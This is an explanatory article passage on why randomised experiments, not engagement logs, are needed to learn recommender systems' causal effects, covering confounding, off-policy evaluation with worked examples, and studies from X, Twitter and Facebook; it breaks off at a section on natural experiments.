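# Using experiments rather than engagement data to learn what recommender systems do

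## What recommender systems do and what it means to know their effects

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Social networks use recommenders to build feeds, music and video services use them to choose what plays next, and news sites and shops use them too. The service logs users' scrolling, clicking and watching, and engineers train the system on this engagement data. One way to study how a recommender affects its users is to analyse the same data. The alternative is to run a randomised test (called an A/B test in industry), which assigns users by chance to different versions of the system and compares what happens to them.

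An analyst with the complete click log of X, formerly Twitter, could find out whether people who see many angry partisan posts also share many of them. But she could not use the log to determine whether the posts in their feeds had made them more hostile to their political opponents, because people who are already angry may follow angrier accounts, and clicks are a poor record of how people feel about the other party.

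Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether the amount of partisan hostility in people's feeds affects how they feel about the opposing party. In the summer of 2024 they recruited X users in the United States, 1,256 of whom completed the study, and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week the extension pushed such posts down the feed for one randomly chosen group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their usual order. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw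 more ended 2.48 points colder than theirs. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Engagement logs record which things occurred together under the existing system, while an experiment estimates what would change if the system were different.

### How a feed comes about

Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Billions of items can remain, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). That is too many to examine closely, so a fast, rough filter picks out candidates. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual number at a few hundred to a few thousand. For posts from a Facebook user's own connections, it is about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

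Heavier models then predict how the user would respond to each candidate. Meta counts more than 100 such models in Facebook's feed ranking, covering for instance the chance that a user will comment on a post, watch its video or hide it. The code that X released in May 2026 predicts fifteen actions and combines them into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more contentious post, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks higher, even though people are less likely to like it and more likely to report it. Choosing the weights therefore requires a decision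 about what the platform is for, which cannot be made from predictions alone.

The system sorts the candidates by score and usually adjusts the final order for variety. X, for example, lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly. The user then responds, the service logs the response, and engineers retrain the models on the new log, which contains reactions only to items that earlier models selected.

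Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of behaviours that arise in ordinary use and are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is imperfect, since a long pause over a post can mean interest or disgust. Platforms therefore supplement behavioural data with surveys. Facebook, for example, asks some users whether a post was worth their time and trains models to predict the answers.

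### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

A feed's effect on someone is the difference between what happened and what would have happened on another feed. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be a user's warmth towards the other party after a week on an altered feed, and Y(0) the same user's warmth after the same week on the ordinary feed. The causal effect for that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because the user lives through the week only once. The same problem arises every time a recommender chooses what to show. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, define potential outcomes by the item shown, and the data never include the user's reaction to the item left out.

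Researchers can hope to estimate the effect averaged over many people, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], known as the average treatment effect. An invented example with four users shows why how people come to be on each feed matters so much.

| User | Warmth on altered feed, Y(1) | Warmth on ordinary feed, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| B | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| C | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 0 |

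The average effect is 2 degrees. Now suppose the users choose their own feeds, and A and C, who are friendlier to begin with, pick the altered one. An analyst sees 40 and 55 in one group and 22 and 30 in the other, an average difference of 21.5 degrees. The feed didn't cause most of that difference, since A and C would have been 17.5 degrees warmer than B and D even if all four had used the ordinary feed.

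This distortion is confounding. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) defines it as what happens when an unmeasured feature influences both the treatment and the outcome. Personalisation makes confounding hard to avoid because a recommender is meant to give different people different things. Users' own choices add to it. Several studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that this could happen simply because people follow accounts that post emotional things, rather than because of ranking algorithms.

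Randomisation removes the problem by letting chance decide who gets which feed, so a user's temperament cannot influence the assignment. There are six ways to put two of the four users on each feed. The difference between the groups ranges from −17.5 to 21.5 degrees across these six draws and averages exactly 2. The method is right on average, but a single small test can be badly wrong, so real tests need many people. Even with 727 participants in the half of their study that reduced hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues could only place the effect between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees, at the conventional 95% confidence level.

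### Compared with what, and for whom

The question "Does the feed make people more hostile?" is too vague to test because it leaves out what the feed is being compared with. Researchers have to name an intervention, the specific change whose effect they want to measure, and different interventions give different answers.

Piccardi and colleagues changed users' exposure to hostile posts but left most of X's ranking alone. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues made a much broader change. For about seven weeks in 2023, they assigned nearly 5,000 users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. They found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*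 (2026) tested several alternative rankings, which together reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Adding posts from a balanced list of verified news sources reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations.

These studies address different questions, so their results need not conflict. A chronological feed can contain many hostile posts, so switching to one is an imprecise way to reduce them. Piccardi and colleagues give this as a reason why earlier experiments had mixed results. The studies also differ in year, participants and measures, so the type of intervention may not fully explain the difference in results.

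Even after fixing the intervention, researchers have to choose an estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. Comparing all participants by assignment gives the effect of being asked and paid to use a feed, which is different from the effect of actually using it. The two estimates were very similar in this experiment, but they may not be when fewer people comply.

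Defining an effect also requires choosing how many people get the change. Writing Y(1) and Y(0) for a single user assumes that her outcome depends only on her own assignment. That is doubtful on a social network, because if a calmer feed leads one user to write calmer posts, her followers in the control group read them too. This is called interference. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) represents it by writing each user's outcome as Y(**Z**), where **Z** lists every user's assignment. A company planning a launch usually wants the global treatment effect, the difference between giving the change to everyone and giving it to no one. Comparing two groups on the same platform may not measure this effect accurately. The participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study were scattered across all of X, so they are unlikely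 to have changed one another's feeds much. For the same reason, the study does not show what would happen if X reranked everyone's feed.

### Four questions about "the algorithm"

Complaints about "the algorithm" tend to mix four questions: what the system shows, how it affects behaviour on the platform, how it affects the person, and how it affects society. People often use evidence about one of these questions as if it settled another.

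The easiest effect to study is what a system shows people. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected, for 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have displayed and the ten most recent from accounts each user followed. Among the political tweets, readers judged that those the algorithm selected expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity towards the other side. The missing-outcome problem almost disappears here, since software can fetch both feeds for the same person at the same moment. Some of it remains because past recommendations may have influenced which accounts the person follows.

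Measuring effects on behaviour requires a comparison between people. When Gauthier and colleagues moved users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, a combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and the users' likelihood of following conservative political activists rose by 0.18. Once a platform has randomised the feed, it can measure such outcomes directly from its own log.

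Feelings, beliefs and well-being leave no such trace, so researchers generally have to ask people about them. The same experiment found that switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and well-being did not change detectably in either case. From the engagement figures alone, an observer would have learned that people used X more, but not that their views had shifted.

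Effects on society are harder still to determine, because the outcome belongs to a whole population. For this reason, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) separate individual effects from systemic ones in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. Recommendations might lead each shopper to buy a wider range of products while shoppers as a whole converge on the same few. National trends are also a weak guide to causes. Stray and colleagues note that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that several countries with similar internet use show no such rise. This counts against social media as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule out that it contributed.

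### Platforms that log and platforms that experiment

A platform is data-driven to the extent that it logs what users do, trains models to predict their behavior and ranks items by those predictions. It is experiment-driven to the extent that it randomly assigns users or items to different conditions, compares the outcomes and records the assignments. Both terms describe practices, and large platforms use both.

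Stray and colleagues describe a process in which engineers typically check a change against old data, then run an A/B test on a small group of users, and gradually extend the change if the results look good. According to *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024), a large platform runs hundreds of experiments every week. Companies rarely publish them, which is one reason Thorburn and colleagues want outsiders to have legal access to experiments. Most of these experiments serve product decisions. Pappalardo and colleagues describe platforms' internal tests as a routine way to compare recommenders and maximise engagement. A company can therefore know quite precisely how a new ranking changes time spent on the platform without knowing whether it changes how users feel about their neighbours' politics.

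Firms also tend to record less about assignments than they could. Even outside formal tests, many recommenders choose items partly by chance, and each such choice can serve as a tiny experiment if its probability is recorded. Athey and colleagues report that firms do not routinely log these probabilities, because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computing power.

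## Why engagement logs cannot settle cause and effect

Take an invented video service with 2,000 users, half of them sports fans. Its recommender suggests a highlights video to 900 of the fans and to 100 of the other users, though anyone can also find the video by searching. Fans watch it 50% of the time with the recommendation and 40% of the time without. For everyone else the rates are 10% and 5%. The log looks like this:

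| | Recommended | Watched | Not recommended | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Others | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 460 (46%) | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) |

The recommendation raises a fan's chance of watching by 10 percentage points and anyone else's by 5. The two groups are the same size, so the true average effect is 7.5 points. Crediting the recommendation with the whole 37.5-point gap between 46% and 8.5% would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

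Most of the gap reflects whom the system picked. Without any recommendation, 36.5% of the 1,000 people it picked would still have watched, against 8.5% of the rest, which accounts for 28 points. The other 9.5 points are a real effect of the recommendation, but only on the people picked, who are mostly fans and respond more strongly than the average user.

*Causality in machine learning*, by Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues, describes the same problem for a newspaper's panel of recommended stories. The algorithm features stories that readers seem likely to open, so comparing the featured stories with the rest mostly measures how well the algorithm predicts. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. In another of the paper's examples, a phone company offers a special deal to the customers it expects to lose. Those customers could well leave more often than the rest even if the deal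 persuaded many of them to stay.

### Adjusting for what the system used

An analyst who knows which users are fans can correct the estimate by comparing fans only with other fans, and non-fans only with other non-fans. The difference is 10 points among fans and 5 among non-fans. Each group makes up half of the users, so the corrected estimate is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 points.

Adjusting for users' recorded characteristics rests on two assumptions, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states formally. Let Z be 1 for users who get the recommendation and 0 for the rest, let Y(1) and Y(0) be a user's responses with and without it, and let X be the user's recorded characteristics. Ignorability means that Z is independent of Y(1) and Y(0) given X. In other words, among users with the same X, those who got the recommendation and those who didn't would show the same distribution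 of responses if both groups got it, or if neither did. Overlap means that 0 < e(X) < 1, where e(X) is the probability that a user with characteristics X gets the recommendation.

Ignorability fails when the system acts on something the analyst can't see. Suppose the system knows which fans' teams played last night, but the analyst doesn't. The 500 fans whose team played watch the video at a rate of 70% with the recommendation and 60% without it. The other 500 fans watch at 30% and 20%. Across all fans, the rates are still 50% and 40%. If the system recommends the video to 480 fans in the first group and 420 in the second, the log will show a watch rate of 51.3% for fans who got the recommendation and 28% for those who didn't. Comparing fans with fans now gives an effect of 23.3 points instead of 10, and the estimate for all users is 14.2 points, nearly twice the true effect.

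Outside researchers are usually in this position. Jeunen and London (2023) point out in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* that the data used to test a recommender often come from an unknown earlier policy, which acts as the confounder. A platform's own engineers would seem safe, since they have every signal that went into each recommendation.

Merkov and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo show how ordinary engineering can bring confounding back. In their simulation, a team adds a second user feature to its click model and later drops it as not worth maintaining. The next model doesn't use the feature but is trained on a log made while the feature still affected recommendations. It picks the wrong items for some users, and the click rate falls for a day, until the team has a log made without the feature. If the team instead runs both versions in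 an A/B test and trains them on a pooled log, the simpler version stays confounded for as long as the test lasts. Training each version on its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data.

Overlap fails if the system recommends the video to all 1,000 fans. The log then contains no fans who went without the recommendation, so the 40% rate never appears in it. The log is consistent with any effect on fans from −50 to +50 points, and any average effect on all users from −22.5 to +27.5 points. An analyst can narrow these ranges only by adding an assumption, and different assumptions can fit the log equally well. For example, if the recommendation adds 5 points for fans, as it does for others, the average effect is 5 points. If it instead doubles a fan's chance of watching, as it does for others, the average effect is 15 points.

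D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that collecting more information about users makes ignorability easier to believe but overlap harder to satisfy. Many methods require every user's probability of being shown an item to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. D'Amour and colleagues show that, with many characteristics, this forces the users who were shown the item and those who were not to be nearly identical on average. Personalisation makes the two groups differ, because it chooses items based on users' characteristics.

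When a recommender follows a fixed rule, an analyst who has every signal the rule uses can predict each recommendation exactly. The probability that a user is recommended an item is then always 0 or 1, so she cannot compare users who have the same signals but got different recommendations. If she lacks some of the signals, she can find apparently similar users who did and did not get the recommendation, but she cannot be sure they really are similar. One solution is for the system to choose some recommendations at random.

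### What a larger log leaves unchanged

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, but adding users doesn't reduce confounding. With 2,000 users, the 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted gap in the log is 34.0 to 41.0 points. With 2 million users behaving in the same way, it would be 37.4 to 37.6, which is far more precise but still wrong by 30 points. A randomised test on the original 2,000 users would usually land within about 4 points of the true effect.

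In practice, analysts adjust for hundreds of characteristics, and the remaining bias may be much smaller than 30 points. But they can't tell from the log how much bias remains, so researchers check observational methods against randomised tests of the same question.

### Yesterday's model in today's data

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the feedback loop between recommendations and retraining in communities of 100 users, with several kinds of recommender. Users' choices grew more alike, and repeated retraining strengthened the effect, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from what they chose. Those who benefited least were those whose behaviour converged most. The simulation assumes that tastes stay fixed, so it shows that the loop can have these effects but does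 not measure their size on any real platform.

The loop also distorts evaluation. Engineers often test a candidate recommender by hiding part of the log and checking how well the candidate predicts it. Chaney and colleagues warn that this favours candidates resembling the old system, and the sports example shows by how much. The log contains 545 watches, 460 of them by the 1,000 people the old system picked. A candidate that picks the same people gets credit for 460 watches, while one that picks the other 1,000 gets credit for 85. Yet if the service launched the second candidate, total watches would fall only from 545 to 505, because many fans find the video without help.

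*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports evidence of this from a dataset in which users had seen items at random. When the deployed model favoured popular items, for example, the feedback it collected leaned towards popular items too, and so did the evaluation of later models. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) propose adjusting for the system's past predictions of what each user would like. A platform can do this from its records, but like any adjustment it needs overlap, so it can't help where those predictions fully determined what each user saw.

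### Outcomes that the log does not hold

If some of the fans who watched the highlights stayed up too late and regretted it, the log would look the same. Stray and colleagues list poor self-control and lack of information among the reasons people's choices may not reflect their preferences.

Models trained to predict survey answers, like Facebook's, give engineers a better target than clicks, but they still don't show what causes satisfaction. If such a model predicts that people who watch many long videos will report being satisfied, the prediction is based on a correlation under the current feed, and showing everyone longer videos might not make them happier.

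### Estimating a new system from an old log

Logs can nevertheless support some causal conclusions. If a recommender makes some of its choices by chance and records the probabilities, analysts can estimate how a different recommender would have performed without launching it. This is called off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible recommendation for each user. Joachims, London and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations as treatments*, also call it offline A/B testing. A live test, by contrast, can take weeks, needs production-ready code, and exposes real users to a system that may turn out to be worse.

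Let x be what the system knows about a user, a the item it recommends and r the user's response, for instance 1 for a watch and 0 otherwise. The old policy recommends a with probability π₀(a|x) and the new one with probability π(a|x). The value of the new policy is the average response it would produce:

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) × E(r | x, a) ]

where the outer average runs over users. The log contains responses to items that the old policy chose, so the trick is to multiply and divide by the old probability:

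V(π) = E[ Σₐ π₀(a|x) × (π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) × E(r | x, a) ]

This is now an average over the old policy's own choices, with each response multiplied by a ratio of probabilities. The log is a sample of those choices, so an ordinary average over its n records estimates the value:

V = (1/n) Σ r × π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

Statisticians call the probability of a choice under the old policy its propensity, and they call the formula the inverse propensity score estimator. The estimator gives a large weight to a choice that the old policy rarely made but the new one would often make, because that choice represents many similar ones missing from the log.

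Suppose the service in the original table had recommended the video at random, with a 0.9 chance for each fan and a 0.1 chance for each other user. To estimate how many people would watch if the service recommended the video to everyone, we count each of the 450 watches by recommended fans as 1/0.9, making 500, and each of the 10 watches by recommended others as 1/0.1, making 100. Watches without a recommendation count zero, because this policy recommends the video to everyone. The estimate is 600/2,000, or 30%. For a policy of recommending the video to nobody, the same method gives (40/0.1 + 45/0.9)/2,000, or 22.5%. The difference is 7.5 points, which is the true effect.

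The analyst could get this answer without knowing who the fans were. She would need only the probability with which the system made each recommendation. These probabilities would also account for signals she couldn't see. For example, if the system had used last night's fixtures to set the probabilities, the recorded values would already reflect them.

### Where the weights fail

In that example, ten people accounted for a sixth of the estimated watches. If 14 of the 100 recommended non-fans had watched instead of 10, which could easily happen by luck, the estimate would have risen from 30% to 32%. Four extra watches among recommended fans would have added only about 0.2 points. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight on each record, is a common measure of this fragility. Here it is 360, so for this question the 2,000 records are about as informative as 360 equally weighted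 ones.

The problem grows quickly as the probabilities shrink. If the old policy had recommended the video to each non-fan with a probability of 0.001, on average one of the 1,000 would have seen it, and each non-fan who saw it would have a weight of 1,000. Usually none of them would watch it, and the estimate would be about 25%. Occasionally one would, and the estimate would jump to 75%. The average over many repetitions is still 30%, but the analyst has only one log and therefore only one of these estimates.

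Joachims and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the variance caused by the weights, though these usually introduce some bias. The weights can be capped, or records with very small propensities can be dropped. Another option is the doubly robust method, which uses a model to predict each response and applies the weights only to correct the model's errors. When the log combines several past policies, Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) found in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* that discarding data from policies that differ greatly from the one under evaluation can even reduce the variance.

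The effective sample size is useful but limited as a warning. In a benchmark with simulated logs, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) found that this measure could rank different logging set-ups by risk but was weak at ranking candidate policies within one fixed log, which is all that most practitioners have.

Some logs contain no randomness to exploit. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, note that large industrial systems often rank items by a fixed rule, because randomising over a huge catalogue is inefficient and risky. In their example, three items can appear in six orders. The old system always uses one order, which the new policy would use 10% of the time. The log has no data on the other five orders, so the estimator in effect counts their value as zero.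 They prove that the resulting estimate is too low by exactly the value the new policy would get from the orders the old system never used.

One workaround relies on the randomness in users' clicks rather than in the ranking. Even under a fixed ranking, people click on some items and not others, so the method weights each click by how likely it would be under the new ranking compared with the old. This works for outcomes that follow a click, such as a purchase, if the value of a clicked item doesn't depend on what else was on the page. The click probabilities usually have to come from a model. An item that the old system never displayed had no chance of a click, so the method can't evaluate it.

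The problem is harder in real feeds, because each recommendation is a whole list. A system can fill ten slots from 500 candidates in nearly 10²⁷ ways, so a log will almost never contain the exact list that a new policy would choose. Estimators for lists get round this by relying on an assumption about how people read them, for instance that they read from top to bottom.

In many systems, the probability of showing a given item is also hard to define. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond IPS* how auctions, caching and business rules at Meta make unrecorded changes to the ranking model's output before an ad appears. They instead estimated the ratios of these probabilities between policies, by training a classifier to tell which policy had produced each ad impression, and checked the results against a live A/B test of five candidate policies. Propensity weighting picked the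 best candidate in 24% of 50 random subsamples of the data, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The best method that used only a response model reached 40%, and combining such a model with weights did slightly better.

This was a hard test because the candidates were nearly tied. The weighted estimates were off by only about 4% on average, but the leading candidates differed by even less. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should have gone to a live test. They also derive an upper limit on the error of model-based estimates. Part of that limit depends on how often a candidate would show ads to users for whom the log has little or no comparable data, and this part does not shrink as the log grows. They suggest using offline results only when this would be rare.

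Slow effects raise another difficulty, because the formula above treats each recommendation as a separate event with an immediate response. Joachims and colleagues describe longer-term outcomes as an open problem. Suppose a service tosses a coin each day to choose one of two feeds for each user, and an analyst wants to know how 30 days of the calmer feed would affect people. Only about one user in a billion would get the calmer feed every day, so a log with millions of days on that feed may still include nobody who had it for all 30. A randomised test avoids this by keeping a group of users on the calmer feed for the whole month.

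### Reserving traffic for chance

Off-policy evaluation depends on randomness, so some services add it deliberately. A simple method called epsilon-greedy usually shows the item that seems best and occasionally shows a random one. In a large catalogue, this gives every other item only a tiny chance of appearing. If 1% of choices are random across 10,000 items, an item that isn't a user's apparent favourite has a one-in-a-million chance of being shown to them, and a single click on it can carry a weight of a million.

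Researchers have released several datasets with random exposure, but the early ones are small. In a music dataset from Yahoo!, 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs, and in one called Coat, 290 people recruited online each rated 16 random coats. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that so few ratings per person may miss much of what someone likes, which makes evaluations on these datasets noisy even though they are unbiased.

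The Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN ran two recommendation policies side by side for a week in November 2019. One chose items uniformly at random, and the other adapted to past clicks. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released the logs in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, along with the probability of each choice. In the main campaign, 0.35% of random recommendations drew a click, against 0.50% of adaptive ones. To collect the randomized data, the site gave up about 2,000 clicks over roughly 1.4 million recommendations.

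Because both policies ran, Saito and colleagues could use one policy's log to predict the other's click rate, then check the prediction. With 300,000 records from the adaptive policy, propensity weighting missed the random policy's click rate by about 0.05 percentage points, a third of the gap between the two policies. With 10,000 records, it missed by 0.19 points, more than the gap itself. In two of the three campaigns, the best estimator changed with the amount of data, and an analyst with only one log can't check which estimator to trust. The policies chose among at most 80 items, far fewer than most recommenders handle.

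*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in the feed of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The dataset records 1,186,059 such replacements and twelve kinds of response, including likes and viewing time. It covers 27,285 of the more than 200,000 users selected, because Gao and colleagues dropped anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos. The dataset therefore probably overrepresents heavy users. Since the pool was a tiny part of the app's catalogue, the data give an unbiased picture only of reactions to those videos.

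How a service randomises determines which effect it can measure. Muralidharan and colleagues, who did this work at Google, distinguish withholding recommendations at random from making them at random. In the sports example, withholding the video from a random subset of the people the system picked would measure the 9.5-point effect on that group. Recommending it at random across all users would measure the 7.5-point average. But random recommendations can be unnatural, and a reader who sees a few dull stories may stop looking at the panel. A gentler option is to add noise to each story's score, which changes the choice only between stories with similar scores. This is more realistic, but the data are harder to interpret. At Google the two approaches gave similar answers.

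Muralidharan and colleagues also found that adding a little random data to the training set helps little, because the ordinary data outweigh it. They had more success using the random data to estimate how much prominence raises the chance of a click, and the far larger ordinary log to learn which stories suit which readers.

Services can also reduce the amount of random traffic they need by favouring plausible items. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that would recommend only the ten best. A thousand records from a policy that randomised among the ten items with the highest rough estimates were as informative as 100,000 records from one that randomised over everything. The reduction depends on knowing roughly what the new policy will recommend. The narrower log will be of little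 or no use if engineers later want to evaluate a policy that favours obscure items. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform randomisation protects best against the worst case when a service knows neither which policies it will want to evaluate nor what its users like.

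## Observational estimates compared with randomised ones

In a within-study comparison, researchers estimate the effect of a change from observational data alone and compare the result with that of a randomised test of the same change. They use the difference to measure how much bias remains after adjustment.

### Settings that users can switch off

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, made four such comparisons at Twitter, each with millions of users. They were responding to the criticism that platforms experiment on people without asking them. When users control a setting, some keep it on and others switch it off, so platforms can compare the two groups without an experiment. If comparing them this way gave the right answers, platforms could experiment less.

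Three of the settings involved personalisation. Twitter's algorithms chose activity to highlight in push notifications, did the same in emails, and ranked the timeline. The outcome for the notifications and emails was minutes spent on Twitter, and the outcome for the timeline was minutes spent there. The fourth setting was a quality filter, which hid notifications that a model classified as low-quality. Its outcome was how often users blocked strangers who had mentioned them.

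In each case, Twitter had randomly placed some users in a control group that never got the feature. Users in the treatment group got it by default but could opt out, and between 1% and 10% did. Subtracting the control group's average outcome from the treatment group's gives the intention-to-treat effect. This understates the effect on people who kept the feature, because the treatment group includes some who had switched it off. The benchmark corrects for that:

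effect on those who kept the feature = intention-to-treat effect / share of the treatment group who kept it

The formula assumes that being in the treatment group made no difference to people who opted out. That would be false for a feature with lasting effects. For example, someone who turned off Twitter's suggestions after finding friends through them differs from someone who never had any suggestions. Milli, Belli and Hardt did not expect this problem in their four cases.

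The observational estimates came from comparing users who kept each feature with those who opted out, ignoring the control group. An invented example shows how wrong such an estimate can be. Suppose 95% of users keep the personalised timeline and spend 30 minutes a day on it, but would have spent 28 minutes without it. The other 5% opt out and spend 45 minutes. The treatment group then averages 30.75 minutes and the control group 28.85, a difference of 1.9. Dividing by 0.95 gives 2 minutes, which is the true effect. Comparing those who kept the feature with those who opted out gives 30 − 45, or −15 minutes.

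Milli, Belli and Hardt tried four estimators, including this raw difference. Exact matching compared users who were alike in whether their tweets were private, whether they had a profile picture and whether they accepted messages from anyone. Regression adjustment used twelve characteristics, including the account's age and its numbers of tweets and followers, to predict what users who kept the feature would have done without it. The last method used the same twelve characteristics to estimate each user's probability of keeping the feature, then gave more weight to users who had opted out but resembled those who kept it.

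All four did poorly in every setting. The experiments showed that personalised notifications, emails and timelines each increased the time people spent, but every observational estimate of these effects had the opposite sign. For the quality filter, the observational estimates correctly showed a fall in blocking but overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

The weighted estimates had passed the usual check, since the two groups were closely balanced on almost all of the twelve characteristics after weighting. An analyst without the experiment would have found this balance reassuring and still reported that personalisation drives people away.

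Milli, Belli and Hardt offer two explanations for the reversed signs. Heavy users may be more likely to explore their settings, or people who opt out may be those who enjoy Twitter more without personalisation and so use it more. The data do not show which is right. The timeline benchmark is also less secure than the other three. People can switch between timelines, so the comparison kept only users who stayed with one type throughout, and dropping people for what they did after assignment can undo some of the balance that randomisation created.

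Milli, Belli and Hardt argue that the failure reflects a "Catch-22". One reason to give users control is that nobody can model their preferences well enough to choose for them. But those preferences affect both the choice and the outcome, so an observational estimate has to adjust for them. For example, people tend to switch off whatever makes Twitter worse for them, and those who have a better time stay longer. The authors concede that this is not a formal contradiction, because an analyst needs to know only the preferences that matter for one choice and one outcome, which is much less than a full model of the person.

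A sceptic could also blame the data, which included only twelve characteristics, most of them describing an account's whole history. Recent activity might have been more informative, but the researchers had no good way to use it. They could have measured a user's tweets in the week before opting out, but users who never opted out have no corresponding week.

### Ads that an auction assigns

The Catch-22 is less of a problem when software determines who sees something, because a platform could in principle record everything the software used. On Facebook, for example, an automated auction chooses each ad based on advertisers' bids and on predictions of how the user will respond.

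In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) checked observational methods against 15 ad experiments on Facebook in the United States. They found that in half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used.

In a later and much larger study, *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including interests, recent dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own predictions of how likely the user was to respond. As at Twitter, they set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not, perhaps because they visited Facebook less or because other ads won the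 auctions.

They used two methods, propensity matching and double machine learning. Propensity matching sorted users into 100 bands by their estimated probability of seeing the ad, then compared users who saw it with users who didn't within each band. Double machine learning is a form of the doubly robust method that uses machine learning to predict both exposure and outcome, and applies each model only to users it was not trained on. The table gives the median lift for three kinds of action. Lift is the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of an action among people who saw the ad.

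| Type of action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These medians understate how unreliable the estimates for individual campaigns were, because some were far too high and others too low. With double machine learning, the median error was 115 percentage points for early actions, 103 for intermediate ones and 57 for late ones. The version published in 2023 changed these figures only slightly.

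Adjustment with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the truth than the raw comparison did in about four out of five cases. But it removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of action.

Part of the difficulty is that ads have small effects. For late actions such as purchases, the median campaign produced about two extra per 10,000 people who saw the ad, so even a slight difference in shopping habits between the groups can outweigh the effect. The estimates were better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also better where few people would have acted without the ad, perhaps because selection then had less to distort. The errors were still large in both cases.

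Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". To correct for the selection, an analyst would need to know the probability that an ad entered each auction, won it and appeared on the user's screen. Platforms typically do not keep the records needed to calculate that probability. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and Gordon and colleagues doubt that any company could justify the cost of storing them when it can run an experiment instead.

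### Traffic shocks on Amazon

Researchers can also look for a natural experiment, an event that changed what people saw for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. This can stand in for randomisation without requiring a list of every confounder, though it relies on its own assumptions.

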